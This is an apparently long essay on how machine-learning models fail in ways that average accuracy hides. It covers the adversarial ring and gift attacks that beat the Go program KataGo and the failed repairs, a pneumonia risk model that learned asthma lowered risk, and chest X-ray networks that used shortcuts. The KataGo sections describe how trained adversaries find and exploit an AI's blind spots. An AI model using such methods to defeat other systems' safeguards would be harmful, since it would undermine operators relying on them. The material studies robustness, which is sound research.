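If KataGo meets the adversary in one game out of a million and loses every time, its average win rate falls by at most a millionth, but its worst-case win rate is zero. The 3/n bound on an error rate applies only to the average. A million wins in ordinary games would put a very low limit on how often KataGo loses them, but no limit on how often it loses to an opponent who looks for its mistakes.

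The two kinds of performance also require different evidence. One successful attack shows that the worst case is at least that bad, but a failed attack shows much less because a different one might have worked.

Self-play can leave a weakness in place because the two copies of the program that play each other share it. If both evaluate a ring around the other's stones as safe, self-play gives neither copy a reason to build one. Mathematicians can prove that players approach a strategy no opponent can exploit, but the proof applies to an idealised version of self-play.

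### Three attempts at a repair

After the attack became public, KataGo's developers and the researchers tried to remove the weakness. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The table gives the adversaries' win rates when KataGo, or its replacement, searched with 65,536 visits per move.

| Defence | Adversary's remaining win rate |
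|---|---|
| Practice on hand-made ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 42% |
| A different type of network | 78% |

Wu introduced the first defence in December 2022 by starting a small share of KataGo's practice games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But the researchers trained it further against the repaired networks, and it learned to build rings of a slightly different shape. After Wu added examples of those, another version of the adversary won 56% of its games against KataGo's May 2024 network.

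The researchers also found a new weakness that doesn't involve rings. In the "gift attack", KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, as if it could then capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but it won less often when KataGo searched more. The rule rarely affects which move is best in ordinary games, so a network can play superbly without accounting for it.

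The second defence was to train KataGo against the latest adversary, train the adversary against the repaired KataGo, and repeat this nine times. The final KataGo beat every earlier adversary but still lost 42% of its games to the last one, which had needed only 26% as much computing power. People find the successive rings much alike and about equally easy to handle, but KataGo apparently generalized poorly from one to the next.

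For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues built a new program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points of the board directly. If Wu was right about local methods and convolutional networks were to blame, this program should have done better. It played at a professional level but lost 78% of its games to an adapted adversary. The original adversary, which had not trained against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. These results are evidence against blaming convolutional networks, though a deeper transformer might do better. The researchers now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that always plays an equal opponent may explore too little.

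Some results are more encouraging. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network mixing convolutional and transformer layers significantly reduced the ring attack's success rate from an average of 70.44%. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one known attack takes little computing power. In their arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. They think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe.

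### KataGo in 2026

In an August 2026 interview with Lantz, the American Go teacher Nate Morse said that the most obvious attacks are "sort of patched" and that anyone who tried the ring, the famous version of the attack, on KataGo today would fail. The published tests end with the May 2024 network, and KataGo has changed a great deal since then. Volunteers still contribute computing power to its training, and in April 2026 the project adopted a new, larger network.

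KataGo may still be vulnerable to such attacks. Its 2023 and 2024 networks also resisted the known attack, but researchers then trained a new one that beat them. Morse expects that many other weaknesses exist. He said the ring became famous because people find it easy to understand, and that there is no reason to expect the other weaknesses to be as easy to understand.

Shin Jin-seo used no such trick in his July match against KataGo. In the deciding game he avoided fights and relied on solid territory, as 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) reported. Morse thinks Shin gave up a little of his lead to keep the position simple.

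### What the results had hidden

A beginner at Go who learns that a surrounded group needs two empty spaces to live can apply that rule to a group of any shape. KataGo's network had learned something that gives the same answers as the rule on almost every board in ordinary play, but different answers when a group forms a ring. Its moves had suggested that it had learned the same ideas human players use, such as whether groups are connected, surrounded, alive or dead. Nobody could tell the difference from millions of good moves, because hardly any of those games depended on it.

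The researchers discovered the ring by looking at results, so this doesn't prove that people must inspect a program's reasoning and can't rely on results. They found an opponent that beat KataGo, and only afterwards studied KataGo's network. Unlike the water utility's testers, who would have had to guess a weakness before choosing the right town, the researchers didn't have to guess KataGo's weakness in advance, because the adversary found it.

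The adversary could find a winning strategy because it could lose game after game without harming anyone. A utility can't dig up a million streets to find out which reports mislead its program. Where people can't run such a search, examining the program's reasoning is one of the few ways left to look for this kind of weakness.

### When the weakness matters

Human experts have blind spots too. Morse pointed out that Shin also makes mistakes, and called it "kind of rude" to hunt for KataGo's. He is surely right that nobody should expect a perfect player. But a professional who lost a ring of stones would watch for rings in the next game, whereas the frozen copy of KataGo lost more than a thousand games in a row. Every copy of a program also has the same weakness. People share some weaknesses too, so swindlers can use one script on thousands of victims, but the victims can warn each other.

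The comparison with human experts is most reassuring when a program advises someone who has different blind spots. A Go player who studies with KataGo can question a strange evaluation, and Shin sometimes points out recommendations he considers errors. The comparison is much less reassuring when one program makes decisions alone in thousands of places. Wang and colleagues mention that a similar failure could be disastrous in self-driving cars or automated trading.

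A second defence of KataGo is that these failures happen only when an opponent deliberately causes them. Many people used the program for about three years, and as far as the researchers know, nobody exploited either the passing trick or the ring. This defence works well for the utility, because iron pipes don't adapt to exploit weaknesses in its program. The pipes can still differ from earlier ones, just as patients at a new hospital may differ from those on whom a model was tested, but nobody is choosing the differences to cause the most harm.

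This reply works poorly for fraud detection. Suppose a program catches 99% of ordinary fraud but misses a certain trick 97% of the time, while a human team catches 90% of both. If a share $s$ of fraudsters use the trick, the program catches $0.99 - 0.96s$ of all fraud and does worse than the team once $s$ passes about 9%. The utility could at least estimate how many of its inspectors would change districts, but a bank can't treat $s$ as fixed, because fraudsters copy whatever works.

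People who mean no harm can also end up selecting for a program's mistakes. A chemist might use a model to score ten million possible drugs and then make the ten with the highest scores. Those ten will include an unusual number of molecules that the model overrates, because an error can produce a high score as easily as real promise can. The model's average accuracy over the ten million is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on those ten.

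KataGo's defenders can also point out that it is still far stronger than people in ordinary play. Shin needed two extra stones to win, and Morse estimates that FineArt wins about 90% of casual games against professionals who get the same advantage. That strength matters much more for studying Go than the ring does. KataGo will give a student good advice almost every time, and following an occasional bad suggestion will lose the student at most a game.

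The same reasoning applies to other work where each error is small and only the total matters, such as sorting mail or forecasting electricity demand on a normal day. It doesn't apply when a single failure can do more damage than years of slightly better decisions can offset. KataGo's developers could safely wait for the program to lose to a new attack and then add that attack to its training. The operator of a driverless fleet or a power grid would need to find such failures before anyone else did. Even with a Go program, which is much easier to test, researchers kept finding new failures after each repair.

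## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

In the mid-1990s, researchers from several institutions built computer models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network made the best predictions, but the researchers decided not to try it on patients because another, less accurate model had rated patients with asthma as low risk. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recounted the episode in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), and it has become a standard example in the debate over whether doctors should use programs they can't understand.

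The project was meant to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. High-risk patients would be admitted, and low-risk patients would be treated at home. Home treatment is cheaper and also safer for low-risk patients, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

The researchers compared their models by AUC (area under the curve). In a random pair of patients, one who died and one who survived, AUC is the probability that the model gave the higher risk to the one who died. Tossing a coin would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. On one set of patient records, the neural network scored 0.86, which means it put about 14 in every 100 pairs in the wrong order. Logistic regression, an older method that adds up a weighted score for each patient, scored 0.77, or about 23 wrong pairs in every 100. On a second set of records, the network led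 by only about 0.02.

Another method produced rules that people could read. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule accurately described the patient records. Hospitals had usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than average.

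Nobody could read the neural network to find this rule in it, but the researchers assumed it had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it for asthma, such as retraining it on records without asthmatics, but they worried about what else it might have learned. If doctors also gave pregnant women with pneumonia especially aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, and might recommend sending them home. So the researchers chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the negative weight on asthma and change it.

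The asthma rule contradicted what experts believed, just as AlphaGo's move 37 did. But in this case, experts could explain why the pattern held in the records and why it would stop holding if a hospital acted on it.

### Predicting deaths and choosing treatments

The model's prediction for asthmatics was accurate because it described what happened to them under the care they usually received. If $x$ stands for the facts about a patient and $c$ for the care that the patient gets, then

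$$P(\text{death}\mid x)=\sum_c P(c\mid x)\,P(\text{death}\mid x,c)$$

Suppose that 95% of asthmatics go to intensive care, where 5% of them die, and that the other 5% stay at home, where 30% die. Their recorded death rate would then be about 6%. The real death rate across all patients in the second set of records was about 11%, so a model would be right to rate these asthmatics as having below-average risk. But if a hospital then sent home everyone whose predicted risk was below 7%, about 300 of every 1,000 asthmatics would die instead of about 60.

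To decide whom to admit, doctors need to know how much admission would help, which is the difference between two risks:

$$P(\text{death}\mid x,\text{home})-P(\text{death}\mid x,\text{hospital})$$

The model estimated neither a patient's risk without treatment nor the benefit of hospital care. A low predicted risk can mean that a patient hardly needs treatment or that the usual treatment works very well, and these call for opposite decisions. A high predicted risk can include patients who gain nothing from admission because they will die whether or not they are in hospital.

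As with R.K.'s initials in the water utility's reports, more testing on the same kind of records would not have exposed the problem, because the asthmatics in the test data had also gone to intensive care. But the utility's distribution shift came from rotating its inspectors for reasons unrelated to its program, whereas the hospital would have caused the shift itself by following the model's advice and taking asthmatics out of intensive care.

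### A model that people could read and edit

Caruana and colleagues went back to the second set of records, which covered 14,199 patients, with a newer type of model that people can read. It calculates the probability of death, $p$, from a sum:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\neq j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Each $x_j$ is one fact about the patient, such as age or temperature, and $f_j$ is a curve that converts it into points of risk. The last sum covers pairs of facts that matter in combination, such as age and cancer, and $\beta_0$ sets the average level. Because the model only adds up points, a doctor can see from a graph of each curve what that fact contributes. Each point multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point, and being under 50 subtracts about a quarter of a point.

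The model had 56 terms, one for each of 46 facts about the patient and ten for pairs of facts. The asthma term was negative, so asthma lowered the predicted risk, as it had in the 1990s, but now anyone could see the term and fix it. Caruana and colleagues set each term to average zero across the training patients, so an editor can delete one without changing the average prediction, or redraw the asthma term so that it raises the predicted risk.

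The graphs raised doubts about two more terms that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk of death, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care. Another graph showed that no patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, apparently because hospitals had entered every normal rate as zero.

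The readable additive model lost little or no accuracy. It scored an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two hard-to-read methods that combine many decision trees. The 1990s neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these records, which would put it at about 0.86. But the methods differed least on these records, and Caruana and colleagues give no result for the additive model on the other set, where the network had led by 0.09.

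These scores also describe the model before anyone edited it. Correcting the asthma term would make the model safer for deciding admissions, but it would probably lower the AUC slightly because the pattern is real in the old records.

An editor can't learn from the graph how many points asthma should add, because most of the asthmatics in the records had intensive care. If the model were retrained without the asthma term, related terms such as wheezing might absorb part of the pattern. Editors are also likely to question only the terms that look wrong. Cancer raises the predicted risk of death, as any doctor would expect, so an editor would have little reason to question it, even though some of the increase could come from doctors treating dying patients less aggressively.

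### London's case for accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London discussed the asthma case in 2019 and drew a different lesson from it. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) describe him as a figurehead for those who put accuracy first. Their paper, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found no consensus and no trend over time.

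London argues that medicine often fails to meet the standard that critics set for AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and are still uncertain why it helps. Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. In one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, and they developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than the comparison group.

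London concludes that where people understand causes poorly, careful testing matters more than explanation. This is close to reliabilism, though he is more concerned with patients' health than with what counts as justified belief. A less accurate diagnostic tool misses illnesses and sends healthy people for needless tests. London says a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice" unless solid evidence shows that their benefits offset these harms.

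Near the end of his paper, London argues that people call the pneumonia model biased only because they assume its purpose was to measure how ill patients would be without treatment. If its purpose was to find the patients most likely to die under standard care, he says, it was right about asthmatics. A hospital could use such a model to identify groups who need more care than they usually get. London adds that with fuller data about treatment, even a simple system would have learned that asthmatics are in great danger outside intensive care. He concludes that people should use a model only for the specific decision on which they have tested it.

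London is right that the prediction was true and that the mistake would have been to use it for admissions. Making the model readable doesn't prevent that mistake. He warns that readability may even encourage it, because people who see a plausible pattern tend to take it for a cause. The cancer term is a good example of this danger.

But his answer doesn't explain how the researchers were supposed to discover the mistake. They had built the model for admissions, and its test scores were excellent. They learned that it was unsuitable by reading a rule and comparing it with what they knew about intensive care. A hospital could have run the model in the background while doctors treated patients as usual, but asthmatics would still have gone to intensive care, and the model's low-risk predictions for them would have looked correct. London does recommend trials that measure patients' health, and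 a trial in which doctors followed the model's advice would have exposed the problem, but only by harming asthmatics. The organisers could have excluded asthmatics to protect them, but only if they already knew about the rule.

More complete data would help less than London suggests. To learn how asthma patients with pneumonia do at home, a system needs records of such patients who stayed at home. Few did, and they were probably the mildest cases.

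The comparison with lithium has a similar weakness. Drug trials compare patients who take a drug with patients who don't, so they measure what happens when doctors prescribe it. The pneumonia network's AUC measured how well it predicted deaths, but nobody had measured what happened when doctors used it. Doctors can reasonably prescribe lithium without understanding how it works because they have evidence from trials, which the network lacked.

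London's phrase "lethal prejudice" therefore doesn't apply to the researchers of the 1990s. He aimed it at people who prefer simple models on principle, but these researchers had found a specific danger and had reason to expect others. Still, if the AUC gap of 0.09 had carried over to real admissions, their cautious choice of logistic regression would have led hospitals to send home some patients whom a corrected network would have classed as high risk.

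### Why better predictions may not help patients

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply to London that a model's accuracy affects patients only through what doctors do with it. They point to research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even after seeing it perform well. This tendency is stronger among experts and among users who find a program opaque. A slightly worse model that doctors follow could save more lives than a better one they ignore, so Hatherley and colleagues suggest that preferring accurate black boxes may also be a lethal prejudice.

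Accurate predictions may not lead to better results, as a trial in Copenhagen illustrates. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a program that listened to emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher when it detected a cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it had recognised more arrests than dispatchers did, and sooner. Researchers then randomised whether the dispatcher saw the alerts for each live call. Dispatchers did not recognise significantly more arrests when they saw the alerts.

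The program gave no reasons for its alerts, and Hildt thinks this may have made dispatchers reluctant to act on them. But nobody has studied why they ignored the program. It also raised many false alarms, and a dispatcher who believes a false alarm may send an ambulance that someone else needs. Better training might have helped as much as explanations. The trial is good evidence that accuracy alone can fail to help, but it only weakly supports the claim that explanations would have made the difference.

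Hatherley and colleagues also question whether doctors have to choose between accuracy and readability. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that simple models often do as well as complex ones on the kind of data hospitals keep, and that people can find errors in a model and improve it more easily when they can read it. The additive pneumonia model and the discovery about the missing heart rates both fit this claim.

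Blackman and Veerapen object on mathematical grounds. The explainable models are a subset of all possible models. If $A(m)$ is the accuracy of a model $m$, then

$$\max_{m\,\in\,\text{explainable}} A(m)\;\le\;\max_{m\,\in\,\text{all}} A(m)$$

A rule that allows only explainable models can therefore never raise the best achievable accuracy, and may lower it. In practice, though, nobody searches all possible models, so the best one people find may well be explainable. The inequality also holds only if $A$ means the same thing on both sides. Researchers could measure how well the pneumonia models predicted deaths in old records, but patients needed good decisions about whom to admit. Requiring explainable models can't raise the best achievable accuracy on those records, but it can improve admissions by letting people see where accurate predictions would lead to bad decisions.

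### Doctors can't always explain themselves either

People who defend opaque AI often reply that human reasoning is opaque too. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) worry that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. Human decisions often rest on intuition, and people make up reasons afterwards without realising it.

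The classic evidence comes from a 1977 paper in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that position could have affected them. In a later experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces in photographs. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had picked it. Most didn't notice the switch and sincerely explained a choice they hadn't made.

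The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported in 2022 on research into people's mistaken belief that they understand how other people make decisions. The researchers argue that demanding more transparency from accurate algorithms than from less accurate humans may harm society. The magazine's writer accepts this but points out that someone must first show that the algorithm is more accurate.

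*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2022) defends the double standard, arguing that algorithms should have to be more transparent than people in two kinds of situation. The pneumonia project suggests one reason to treat them differently. Even a doctor who couldn't explain her decisions would be very unlikely to send an asthmatic with pneumonia home on the grounds that asthmatics do well, because she knows why they do well. Her colleagues can assume that a trained doctor has such knowledge, even when she relies on instinct, but nobody can assume that a network that has learned only from records has it.

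In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters (2022) replies instead that people who state a reason also commit themselves to acting on it, and others will criticise them if they don't. So even if the reason didn't cause the original decision, it tends to influence later ones. Peters cites follow-ups to the photograph experiment in which people choosing between the same faces again tended to pick the one they had wrongly defended. In a similar study of political opinions, the change was still there a week later, especially among people who had given reasons.

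A program that explains a black box from the outside has no such effect. It works out plausible reasons for a decision, but the black box will make its next one exactly as before. Peters therefore thinks human decisions can be more transparent than algorithmic ones.

Peters's evidence supports a claim about consistency, but most patients want more than that from a reason. The people in the experiment stuck to a preference that a conjuring trick had given them, and a doctor can stick to a bad reason just as firmly. The commitment is still useful, because if a doctor says she is admitting a patient for his asthma, her colleagues can hold her to that when the next asthmatic arrives, and they can correct her if the reason is wrong.

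His argument also applies only to explanations added to a black box. The additive pneumonia model needs no separate explanation because it calculates its predictions from the points on its graphs, and changing a graph changes every later prediction. The graphs therefore show how the model reached a prediction, which explanations from doctors and black boxes don't reliably do. The double-standard argument may be a reason to tolerate an opaque model when no readable model performs as well, but the opacity of human reasoning is no reason to prefer an opaque model.

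### What clinicians want

*Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* (Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 23 UK clinicians about software that reads electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Most did not particularly mind whether they understood how an algorithm reached its answer, as long as the algorithm was highly accurate. One who worked in emergency medicine said, "In clinical practice, I actually want to know less", because staff already have too much to take in. Others compared the software to their own judgment, which relies partly on instinct.

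The same clinicians mostly distrusted the software they already had. One called it "wildly inaccurate", and several had learned early in their training to ignore it. A junior doctor described her fear when a machine reported a serious heart attack that she could not see on the tracing.

That doctor might have welcomed an explanation, since it could have shown her where on the tracing to look. The researchers showed the clinicians a display that coloured the relevant parts of the recording, and the clinicians liked it, partly because it could help them learn. They seemed to care much less whether the method behind the display was explainable. A few wanted explainable algorithms so that they could know the algorithms' weaknesses or reassure patients.

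The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it through mailing lists and word of mouth. The question also let the clinicians take the software's accuracy for granted, which no hospital can do. But their answer is more reasonable for electrocardiograms than for pneumonia admissions. Whether a patient is having a heart attack doesn't depend on what the doctor does next, so a program that detects heart attacks accurately gives the doctor the information they need. Other tests can also soon confirm the diagnosis.

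Explanations don't guarantee that clinicians will catch errors. Blackman and Veerapen cite research in which clinicians struggled to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones and sometimes followed the inaccurate ones. The researchers who caught the asthma rule had time to study the whole model before anyone used it, whereas a doctor on shift sees one prediction at a time. The best time to examine a model may therefore be before a hospital buys it.

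### Consent to treatment

Doctors also need patients' informed consent. Some of the papers that Blackman and Veerapen review argue that patients can't give it if nobody can explain how a program reached its recommendation. Others argue that consent has only ever required patients to know a treatment's risks and benefits, not how it works. Doctors prescribe lithium, for example, even though they can't tell patients how it works.

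Blackman and Veerapen side with the second group. Doctors sometimes diagnose an illness as idiopathic, meaning that its cause is unknown, or reach a diagnosis by ruling out everything else. Patients consent to treatment after such diagnoses, and ethicists do not treat this as a problem. They argue that a diagnosis made with the help of a black box should be no worse. They also think that many critics confuse an unexplained program with one that decides alone. A doctor can combine a program's output with other evidence and explain her own decision to the patient.

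The comparison is fair up to a point. A doctor who diagnoses by elimination can say which illnesses she ruled out and how, so the patient can tell her if she has overlooked something. With a black box, neither of them knows which facts counted. Blackman and Veerapen's answer works best when the doctor has plenty of other evidence. They say that if the program's output is all she has, she couldn't judge an explanation anyway and would have to rely on how well the program had performed in tests.

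Suppose a doctor, relying on the network's prediction, tells an asthmatic woman with pneumonia that her risk of dying is only 6% and asks whether she would like to go home, and she agrees. The figure is accurate for patients like her, but most of them were in intensive care, and her risk at home is much higher. She has not given informed consent, because nobody told her the risk of going home. She needs to know the risk of each option, or at least what treatment the figure assumes, but she doesn't need to know how the network works.

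Some patients want less information than this. One clinician interviewed by Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues said that nine times out of ten, explaining things to patients just made them more anxious. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries, in which members of the public hear evidence and deliberate. The jurors were less inclined to put explanation ahead of accuracy in health care than in other fields. A patient may reasonably ask the doctor to skip the details, but the doctor still has to know what the figure means.

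### When doctors want to stop treatment

Reasons matter most when patients or their families disagree with the doctors. In intensive care, doctors sometimes propose withdrawing treatment because they judge it futile, meaning it has little chance of bringing a worthwhile benefit. The patient will then usually die. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI could help settle disputes over these decisions.

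They report that lack of transparency is one of the main causes of these disputes. Doctors sometimes tell a family that nothing more can be done when the main reason for stopping treatment is that it costs too much or that another patient needs the bed. The family could answer a claim about survival with a second medical opinion, but to answer a claim about cost they would have to ask whether the hospital is sharing its resources fairly. If a black box only recommended stopping treatment, they couldn't tell which argument to make.

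Prince and colleagues nevertheless think an opaque program's accuracy could outweigh this drawback. Doctors' predictions near the end of life are often inaccurate, and relatives who speak for unconscious patients misjudge the patients' wishes in a third to a half of cases. A better prediction could help a family choose what the patient would have wanted. Prince and colleagues want doctors or courts to keep the final responsibility, and they treat accuracy as necessary but not sufficient. They also note that some explainable models already predict deaths among patients on ventilators accurately. Where such a model exists, a hospital has little reason to choose an opaque one.

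Intensive care made asthma patients look safer than they were, but predictions that treatment is futile can err in the opposite direction, because patients look more hopeless when doctors withdraw treatment. If doctors stop treating everyone with a certain injury, nearly all of those patients die, and a program that learns from their deaths will predict that the next patient with that injury will die too. Doctors then withdraw treatment again, and the prediction comes true. The program would look very accurate even if some of those patients could have recovered with treatment.

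Prince and colleagues suggest giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and learning more from patients whom doctors continued to treat despite a poor prognosis. This would reduce the problem, but those patients may differ from the rest, for example by being younger or having more determined families. The hospital would also have to record why each patient died, including whether doctors had stopped treatment. A family told of a 2% chance of survival can reasonably ask how many of the patients behind that figure were still being treated when they died.

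## Chest X-ray models that relied on the wrong features

The pneumonia researchers of the 1990s could find the asthma rule because their data was a list of named facts, including asthma. A computer receives an X-ray as a grid of brightness values, and a neural network learns on its own which patterns in the grid go with a disease. Those patterns need not be in the lungs. If a hospital with sicker patients also marks its X-rays in a distinctive way, the mark will predict disease too. Researchers call relying on such a feature shortcut learning, and the water utility's program did the same with R.K.'s initials.

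### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether a neural network that reads X-rays stays accurate at hospitals that supplied none of its training images. As far as they knew, nobody had tested this before. They trained the network to detect pneumonia on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. On new images from those two hospitals, its AUC was 0.931, which means that if it compared a patient with pneumonia to one without, it would give the patient with pneumonia the higher score about 93% of the time. On images from a hospital network in Indiana, its AUC was 0.815.

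When the researchers set the network to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, it correctly cleared 71% of the images without pneumonia at its home hospitals but only 23% in Indiana.

Even the score of 0.931 was odd, because the same network scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. It did better on the mixture because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Let $a$ be the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai, and $b$ the share of the other images that come from the NIH. The program orders a pair correctly if the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH. If both come from the same hospital, they tie, which counts as half:

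$$\text{AUC} = ab+\tfrac12\big[a(1-b)+(1-a)b\big]=\frac{a+b}{2}$$

In the test images, $a$ was about 0.92 and $b$ about 0.80, which gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried such a program and got 0.861.

The researchers trained a network to tell the hospitals apart, and it correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. It relied partly on the metal tokens that technicians put in the picture to mark left and right. Covering the tokens would not have solved the problem, because many other parts of the image also revealed the hospital. When the researchers divided a sample of NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

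To test more directly whether the pneumonia network used the hospital, Zech and colleagues put together sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of each set. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, it scored 0.899 on patients from those hospitals and 0.641 on patients from Indiana. Only the split of cases between the hospitals had changed, so this is strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut.

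The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. Networks trained at one of the hospitals also did about as well in Indiana as at the hospital where they were trained. But a network trained at one hospital could still learn shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, a network could always tell whether a portable X-ray came from the wards or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, which the researchers noticed only after looking through the images themselves.

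### How investigators found the COVID-19 shortcuts

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Images of infected patients were scarce, so the groups often took them from one collection and images of uninfected patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way, using 408 positive images that other researchers had gathered from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the collections matched the diagnosis perfectly, so a network could succeed just by recognising which collection an image came from.

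The networks scored AUCs above 0.99 on new images from the collections they had trained on, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on images from other hospitals. Random guessing scores 0.5, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over chance. Simpler networks did no better. Training on positive and negative images from the same region of Spain didn't prevent the drop either.

A test like this shows that something is wrong but not what. It can also miss a shortcut that works at both the old and new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals as well as at the old ones. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both, a network could use sex to raise its score at both.

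Next, the researchers made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a network's answer. Their method gives pixel $i$ of an image $x$ the score

$$\phi_i(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here $f$ is the network's output, $x'$ is a randomly chosen X-ray of an uninfected patient, and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The formula blends the two images in varying proportions and measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel in each blend. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows, the corners of the image and the diaphragm.

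A saliency map shows where the influential pixels are but not what the network detected there. A bright patch over the lungs could mark a sign of disease or the texture that a particular scanner produces. In an interview with the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the researchers worked, Janizek also warned that a system might appear to behave well on a few X-rays and that the problems only become clear over many.

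The researchers then trained one network to edit negative X-rays until another could not tell them from positive ones, and did the same in the other direction. The edits changed the lungs in ways a radiologist would expect, but they also changed the markers and the borders of the images. The COVID-19 detectors usually classified the edited negative images as positive and the edited positive images as negative. This method can reveal differences between the two collections that nobody thought to look for. But a particular detector may not use those differences, and the edits change many things at once.

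DeGrave and colleagues also edited X-rays by hand, making one change at a time. In one example, they put the left-right marker from a COVID-positive image on a negative one, and the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about even. Only four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect. A positive image with a negative image's marker still got a firmly positive result, so the model did not rely on the marker alone. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of another image raised the odds several hundredfold. These edits isolate a cause better than the other methods do, but they can only test features that somebody already suspects.

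The researchers concluded that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. DeGrave thought that few hospitals, if any, had used such networks to treat patients. Later research suggests that careful data collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an open collection that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

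### Race in images where experts see no sign of it

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which most radiologists believed nobody could do. The networks scored AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training images. Hospital markers would not explain this, since the networks also did well when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment.

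Gichoya and colleagues tested several other explanations for how the networks predicted race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Removing the information about bone density from the images made little difference. The networks could still predict race from images so heavily filtered that the radiologists among the researchers could not tell they were X-rays. They usually did almost as well with one ninth of an image as with the whole. Saliency maps did not explain the predictions, because no region consistently mattered.

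Some evidence suggests that indirect clues explain part of the result. When the researchers trained a network on images with an equal distribution of diseases, it scored only 0.75, though a smaller training set might also explain the drop. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* examined ultrasound videos of the heart and found that networks predicted race much less accurately from these videos and did not generalise well across institutions. Those networks seemed to infer race from other characteristics that differ between groups. Nobody has fully explained the signal in chest X-rays, though.

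Gichoya and colleagues suggest that networks trained to find disease appear to use race to do it, but their experiments show only that information about race is available. A network can contain information that has no effect on its answers.

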